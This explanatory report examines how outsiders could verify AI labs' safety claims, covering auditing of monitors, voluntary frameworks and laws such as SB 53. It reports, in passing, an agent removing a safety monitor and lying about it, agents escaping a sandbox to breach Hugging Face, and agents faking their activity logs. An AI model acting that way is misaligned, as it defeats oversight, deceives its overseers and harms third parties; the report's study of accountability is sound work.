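A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of their negative logarithms:

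*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 per cent, *L* is about 0.92. A perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a model at 0.76 would give it about 47 per cent. Despite this seemingly modest gain, OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems when it moved to a model at about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

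Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The figures support the claim that models are becoming more capable while monitoring is at risk of falling behind, but they do not measure how well monitoring works.

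Perplexity has serious gaps even as a measure of capability. It leaves out what models gain from reasoning and from training after the first stage. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of progress separate them. Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's test data come from its internal codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. An auditor inside the company could, and could also check that none of the test files were in the training data.

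### How an outsider could check a monitoring claim

To check coverage, an auditor needs a list of activity from a source other than the monitoring system, such as the records of the company's computing cluster, because the monitor's own logs don't show what it missed. If the cluster records list 10,000 jobs in which models used tools and the monitor has records of 9,500, the auditor can ask what the other 500 were. The auditor also needs to know whether models could alter the records or the monitors. In October, The Vanguard USA reported, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

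Reading a random sample of the logs can reveal common faults, but if ten acts in a million are harmful, an auditor would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. For rare acts, planting staged misbehaviour without telling the staff who handle alerts is more efficient. If they catch 80 out of 100 planted cases, the true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. But staged misbehaviour may be more obvious than the real thing, so the result can overstate the detection rate for real misbehaviour.

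OpenAI did something similar when it replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this test. The test also used an incident that OpenAI had already studied while improving its monitors. Replaying an incident that the monitors' developers had never seen would provide stronger evidence.

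Auditors can also compare the monitor's alerts with incidents found in other ways, such as customer complaints or staff reports. If employees independently reported 20 real incidents and the monitor flagged 15 of them, its detection rate is roughly 75 per cent. If the monitor flagged 60 confirmed incidents in all, the true total is probably about 80.

In March, OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, a monitor that misses almost 10 per cent of such cases could plausibly have flagged them all. If there were only five, so could one that misses 45 per cent. Employees are also most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which should be easier for a monitor to detect.

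An auditor can assess the response by tracing a random sample of alerts through the company's records and noting when the model acted, when the monitor flagged the action, when a person opened the alert and when someone stopped the model. The slowest cases matter more than the average. A team that usually responds in three minutes but takes nine hours on a Sunday night has a weakness that a single well-handled incident won't reveal. The reasons for closing alerts also matter, because a reviewer can achieve fast response times by marking every alert as a false alarm.

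Outsiders can do a little of this without permission. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets behind OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code for computing the score. Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight model whose reasoning is visible. With a closed model, the tester needs the developer to provide the full chain of thought. Summaries are a poor substitute. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing.

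Everything else requires access to the company's records. OpenAI's November agreements give some outside assessors access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged, although Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports restrictions on the assessors' contact with employees. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside stress tests have already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and that the testers had not verified the company's fixes when they published their summary.

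## Voluntary disclosure frameworks: what they fix in advance, and how well they are kept

A laboratory that sees its test results before deciding what to publish can leave out whatever looks bad. It gives up some of that freedom if it commits publicly, before seeing the results, to what it will test, what it will report and how it will respond to bad results. Companies have made many such commitments since 2023, alone and in groups. Some laws now require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the companies still decide most of what goes into it.

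### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report weaknesses, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

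Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the other seven commitments or to tell the public whether the companies were keeping them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. There, the large American developers promised to maintain safety frameworks with risk thresholds and to take specific precautions when a model crossed one. This helped make such frameworks common practice. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a count of 12 frontier companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

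Some frameworks now provide for outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, has sections on the timing and contents of its risk reports, on redactions, and on how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the US government would examine frontier models before their public release (law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The government did not publish the terms. On 9 September, policy advocates asked the president to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to the terms unless the terms are public.

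The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
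2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories promised reports to their own boards. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no promise to publish the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore examine six different things and all report success.

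Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies later accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for their controls. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Anyone can check whether a company announced its process on time, but a company can hire an auditor without telling the public who it is or what the auditor found.

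### What a written promise makes visible

A promise lets outsiders notice when a company departs from it. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Readers did not have to decide for themselves whether that score was alarming, because the company had recently called anything above 50 per cent unacceptable.

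Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She answers that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Whoever is right, xAI could have avoided the dispute by writing the exception into the framework a week earlier. An exception is much less convincing when a company announces it only after a model has failed.

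xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent, just under the limit. The model may have become more honest, or xAI may have adjusted it until it passed this particular test. Results from other honesty tests that xAI had not used during development would help to distinguish the two.

The threshold worked as a check because xAI had named the test, the failing score and the consequence, and because the result became public. Many promises are much vaguer. In 2023 the companies committed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams". To score this, Wang and colleagues had to invent a criterion, which required a company to name such a team and indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. A company could reasonably dispute its score by saying that it had never promised to meet that criterion.

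The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that none of the promises covered. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

### Why silence might reveal bad news

Companies have not promised to disclose many of the things outsiders want to know. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers can often learn the truth anyway, because a seller with good news will disclose it and buyers will assume the worst of one who stays silent.

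Suppose three laboratories have run the same safety test and scored 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores, but not which laboratory got which. If no laboratory publishes its score, customers assume each one scored 60, the average.

1. The laboratory with 90 publishes its score, because customers would otherwise take it for a 60.
2. Customers now know that the two silent laboratories have 60 and 30, so they treat each as a 45. The laboratory with 60 therefore publishes too.
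3. One laboratory is still silent, and customers know that its score is 30.

The reasoning works for any number of laboratories. Let *q* be one laboratory's score and *s* the average score of those that stay silent. A laboratory gains by publishing if *q* > *s*. Unless all the silent laboratories have the same score, at least one is above their average, so it publishes. This lowers *s*, which gives the next one a reason to publish, until only the laboratories with the lowest score stay silent.

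If this argument applied well to AI laboratories, outsiders could read every missing result as a bad one, and written promises would add little. But it holds only if readers can check what companies disclose, readers know what information a company has, and disclosure places little burden on the company.

#### Whether readers can check the claims

In the example, a laboratory may stay silent but cannot lie. If the laboratory that scored 30 could claim 90 without being caught, customers would have no reason to believe a claim of 90 from any laboratory, and the best laboratory would gain nothing by publishing its score.

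In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether someone could validate each one using only the information released with it. He could directly verify about 13 of them (21 per cent). Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed to repeat the test.

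The sample is small, and a claim that readers cannot check may still be true. But a developer could correct two of the three common faults by writing more carefully, without giving anyone access to its weights. For example, instead of saying that a model "rarely" deceives users, a company can state how many trials it ran, what instructions it used and how it defined deception.

A larger study gives a somewhat better result overall, but a poor one for safety. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a set of benchmarks run at Stanford. She rated 38.1 per cent of all claims as well supported, but only 26.3 per cent of the safety claims. She found no substantiation for 28.1 per cent of the safety claims. Many models on Hugging Face come from small developers, so these figures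 do not directly measure the system cards of the largest laboratories.

Readers may also need expertise that even governments lack. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably could not investigate a company's misleading disclosure about its training data. It recommends that governments not demand disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build the means to do so.

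#### Whether readers know what the company knows

Silence is a bad sign only if customers know that the laboratory has a result to hide. Suppose there are six laboratories, two each with true safety levels of 90, 60 and 30, and only one of each pair has run the test. The tested laboratories at 90 and 60 publish their results. The tested laboratory at 30 stays silent, as do the three untested ones at 90, 60 and 30. These four average 52.5, so customers treat the laboratory hiding a 30 as if its safety level were 52.5.

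Outsiders usually do not know which tests a laboratory ran, on which internal models, or how many times. A company may even benefit from skipping a test if it expects to dislike the result, because it can then truthfully say that it has nothing to report.

A promise to run a specified test and publish the result by a set date removes this excuse. If the company publishes nothing by then, it either broke its promise to run the test or is withholding the result. Voluntary frameworks are therefore most useful where this excuse is the reason the economic argument fails.

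#### Whether disclosure is cheap

Suppose that publishing harms a laboratory as much as losing 20 points would, because competitors learn from its methods and attackers learn about its defences. The laboratory with 90 still publishes. Publishing would raise customers' estimate of the laboratory with 60 from 45 to 60, a gain of only 15, so that laboratory stays silent and customers can no longer distinguish it from the laboratory with 30.

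A company that protects its model weights well probably has good reason to say little about how it does so, because a detailed account of its defences would help thieves. Outsiders should therefore be slow to infer that a quiet company is badly protected. This does not excuse complete silence, since Wang and colleagues found that for each of the three weight-security items they looked for, at least one company had published something.

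Disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors disclose less. If it is the only one to report that its model sometimes deceives users, its product may look worse than others that deceive users more often. A common framework can reduce this disadvantage by making all companies report the same thing. The Accord does not yet do this, since its signatories have no shared test and have not promised to publish results.

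### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers each made all 480 judgments independently, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 judgments, about 76 per cent, and all four researchers discussed the rest.

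The average company earned 53 per cent of the points. OpenAI was highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent.

The study measures how well outsiders could tell, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, whether those companies were keeping their promises. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. A company may have kept a promise without saying so, which is why the scores don't show that the companies broke half of their promises. A point doesn't prove compliance either, because it shows only that the company published a suitable document.

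Outsiders could tell least about weight security, where the average score was 17 per cent (8 of 48 points) and 11 companies scored zero. That average counts Palantir as zero, following the study's text. The study's table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect, but Meta develops its own models and also scored zero.

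The best average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleadingly high because companies without models that generate either received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent.

Public reporting is a more direct test of the economic argument. All 16 companies had published some information about their models' capabilities, but only five had published safety evaluations. Descriptions of capabilities help sell a product. If customers had reliably assumed the worst about missing safety results, more of the other 11 companies would have had a reason to publish theirs.

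Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Salesforce counted its reward scheme for reporting software flaws towards its commitment to outside testing, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic set a better example with a web page that lists each commitment beside the steps it says it has taken, so readers can at least try to check them.

The study cannot show how much the commitments changed. The highest-scoring companies might have published just as much without them. To find out, someone would have to compare what the companies did before and after signing, and look at similar companies that never signed.

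#### Later scores

The Future of Life Institute judges companies more broadly in its Summer 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

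The four companies that had not answered the survey also had the four lowest scores, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would predict. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because not answering can itself lower a grade. The institute counts taking part in the survey as one of its indicators, and the experts have less evidence about a company that does not answer. Z.ai, which answered, also scored only slightly higher than Alibaba, which did not (0.88 against 0.87, on a scale that goes up to 4.3).

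Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, so the grades depend on the experts' views of what matters. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which reflects its policy views more than how it tests models. The institute's index is therefore better for finding specific gaps than for deciding whether a company graded C is safer than one graded D.

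The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, scores developers only on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from training data to a model's effects on society. In its December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New indicators and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, may explain part of the fall. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can disclose much more than the average, though IBM faces different commercial pressures from frontier laboratories.

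### Disputes over what a rule means

A written rule can still leave room for dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Critics said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

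According to Gallagher, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but its reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability it cannot reliably measure, so no one can say with confidence when the safeguards are required. A company in this position could decide in advance to treat the ability as present whenever it cannot rule that out.

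Google had a similar dispute in the same month. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published one, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

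A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update. If so, users had access to a frontier model for seven days while Google referred questions to an evaluation of its predecessor. Her inference is plausible but unproven, and Google may have run adequate tests before the launch. Because it did not publish any results at the time, outsiders could not tell whether the report was late or the evaluation had not been done.

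In these cases the critics and the companies mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether a rule applied. The company that had written the rule also decided what it meant, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale. A company that wanted to be believed could name an outside arbiter in its framework and promise to publish the arbiter's decision.

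### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most contested change to a framework came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version had set out capability levels and the protection each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. The third version dropped this commitment.

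Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

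Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to thezvi. Some concluded that laboratories' safety promises are worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he spoke for himself and not for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

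On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic changed its promise in a way that the promise itself allowed. That differs from xAI's release of a model that had failed the company's published limit. But if a customer or legislator trusted Anthropic in 2025 because it had promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind, they lost that reason in February 2026, whether or not the promise allowed the change.

#### The case for revising

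Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the first ones before anyone knew which tests would work or which safeguards would be practical. xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and six months later the company replaced it with a version that contained an actual threshold. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework.

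Karnofsky also argued that the old policy endangered honest reporting because it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". An employee interpreting an ambiguous test knows that concluding the system has such a capability may halt a training run on which the company's future depends. Karnofsky considered this pressure real, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

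This is a serious argument, because a strict threshold is useful only if the company measures honestly whether a model has crossed it. Admitting that a model is risky is easier when the admission no longer stops anything automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February. This fits Karnofsky's argument, but the company had also just discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off on some platforms for a year, and it could hardly have kept the old rating.

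The new policy makes it easier for the company to admit danger, but such a finding now leads first to a report, whereas it was supposed to lead to a pause under the old policy. Readers therefore have to trust the company to act on what it has found.

#### The objection that a rewritable rule does not bind

In July 2024, about a year and a half before the change, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company that began with safety as its aim would come under pressure to put profit first.

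A promise that a company can rewrite still has some force, because rewriting it in public damages trust. The company will keep the promise as long as it would lose more in reputation than it would gain by dropping it. When Anthropic first pledged to pause, in 2023, it had much less revenue to lose, so it had little to gain by dropping the pledge. That gain rose as the business grew and competitors caught up, but nothing in the policy made the loss of reputation rise with it. The promise was therefore weakest when a pause would have cost the company most, which is also when models are likely to be most dangerous.

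Other companies' behaviour affects *K* too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally by the summer of 2026. A company attracts much less attention for dropping a promise when three others have already done so. Over the same period, several of these companies expanded their reporting and the scope of their frameworks. Overall, the revisions have given the public more information but committed the companies to fewer costly actions.

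Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, in which several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. This would remove the competitive disadvantage that Kaplan described. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken the promise.

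A company could make its own rules harder to discard without making them permanent. For example, it could announce each change six months before it takes effect, or apply the old rules to every model already in training. Critics, customers and lawmakers would then have time to respond, and the company could not rewrite a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

Gallagher doubts that any such procedure is enough while companies decide what their own rules require. An audit showing that a company followed an undemanding policy provides little assurance. She points to financial reporting in the United States, where a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that lawmakers should not define technical standards for AI, because the technology changes too quickly and technologists understand it better.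 The two positions are compatible if independent experts write the standards. Under the Accord, the signatories are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves, and each will hire the auditor that assesses its controls.

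## Legal duties: what changes when a false report is unlawful

Since 1 January 2026, California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework or for misleading the public about following it. Other laws go further in some respects. How much these laws justify trusting a laboratory's reports depends on which duties they impose.

### Four duties

A duty to publish requires a company to release certain documents, such as a safety framework. A duty to be truthful forbids it from misleading people in what it chooses to say. A duty to report incidents requires it to tell an authority when certain things go wrong, and a duty to be audited requires it to let an outside body examine its practices and records.

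These duties differ in how well they deal with reports that are false, selective or honestly mistaken:

| Duty | False report | Selective report | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| To publish | Gives outsiders a claim to test | Works if the law names the missing item | Little effect |
| To be truthful | Punishes it, if someone can prove it | Works if the omission misleads | Usually excuses it |
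| To report incidents | May expose it | Works for incidents on the legal list | May expose it after something goes wrong |
| To be audited | Can expose it | Can expose it if the auditor sees the full records | Can expose it before any harm |

A laboratory might run twelve alignment tests and publish only the nine good results. Leaving out the other three is a breach if the law requires every result, but if the law requires only a summary, the state has to show that the summary was misleading.

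### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires developers to publish information, be truthful and report incidents, but not to be audited.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, third-party assessment, and the danger that models used internally will get around oversight. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

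Under SB 53, a company still chooses its own thresholds and precautions. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require it to keep the old promise.

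SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon would probably fall under this rule, but a claim that a model is the most aligned in the world may be too general to be covered.

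The rule also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but both conditions must be met. For example, Anthropic's February risk rating overlooked the platforms where its biological-weapons filters were off. If Anthropic believed the rating, a court applying the exemption would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking those platforms.

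Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty covers models that the public cannot test. But the summaries are confidential, and a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for those assessments.

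Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a passage removed as a trade secret was actually an unfavorable test result.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

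New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, the act and Illinois's SB 315 both define reportable incidents exactly as California does. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which could uncover honest mistakes that a duty to be truthful would excuse.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents from developers. Unlike SB 53, the Act also expressly allows the regulator to check a developer's claims by testing the model or appointing independent experts to test it. The Commission can fine a company up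 to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches that include supplying misleading information.

A developer can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company itself first judges whether either exemption applies, so the regulator has to look closely at how it reached that judgment.

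Some proposals would regulate AI auditors. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations. Licensing can keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it does not by itself give auditors access to a developer's weights or logs.

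### An attack that may not have been reportable

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the duty to report incidents faced its most prominent test so far. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

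1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

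If a foreign state copied a laboratory's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the laboratory to report the theft. Under the EU code, by contrast, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth item could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report, partly because the attack began in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena found the answer less clear. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests might not apply.

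In July, the public also did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes.

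Even a mandatory report could have been very short. On its form, the state must ask for the date of the incident, a plain description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state need not ask how the agents escaped, whether the monitors were on or how long the company took to notice. KQED points out that these reports go to the state, not the public.

The law is narrow partly because legislators amended it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53,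 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that change what the government knows about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, before anyone is harmed. They would also let regulators update the list of reportable events and demand further details. Because this would produce more reports, they suggest allowing more time to report incidents that do not need an urgent response.

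### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

If a company cares only about money, a fine will deter it from misreporting when the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it is greater than what the company gains. With a 10 per cent chance of paying $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. Delaying a major model by a week could easily cost a laboratory more than that. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, so the expected penalty at the same 10 per cent chance would be $30 million.

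A company may also fear that customers will stop trusting it or that a court will order it to change how it works. But a small fine has little effect on a company that does not expect anyone to discover the truth.

Whistleblower protection works mainly by raising *p*, the chance of a penalty. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or retaliating against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Protected employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If these protections raise *p* from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of a $1 million fine rises from $100,000 to $500,000.

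The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find a deleted test may not be protected. The law does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who keeps her job after reporting may still lose the trust of colleagues her career depends on.

The law can make a company preserve and hand over the evidence that competent testers need to assess whether a model is aligned. Penalties and whistleblowers cannot show this. If a researcher reveals that managers concealed three failed tests, the regulator can establish that the company misled the public, but still has to find out how the model behaves when nobody is watching. Penalties and whistleblowers also do not help if everyone at the company believes a mistaken claim.

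A truthfulness rule may also encourage companies to say less. "We found no deception in 2,000 trials" is easier to disprove than "we take alignment seriously", so a cautious lawyer may prefer the second. A duty to publish specific results reduces this problem because a company can't escape liability by being vague.

### The first attempts at enforcement

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without complying with its own framework. OpenAI denied this. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone with legal powers was examining the claim.

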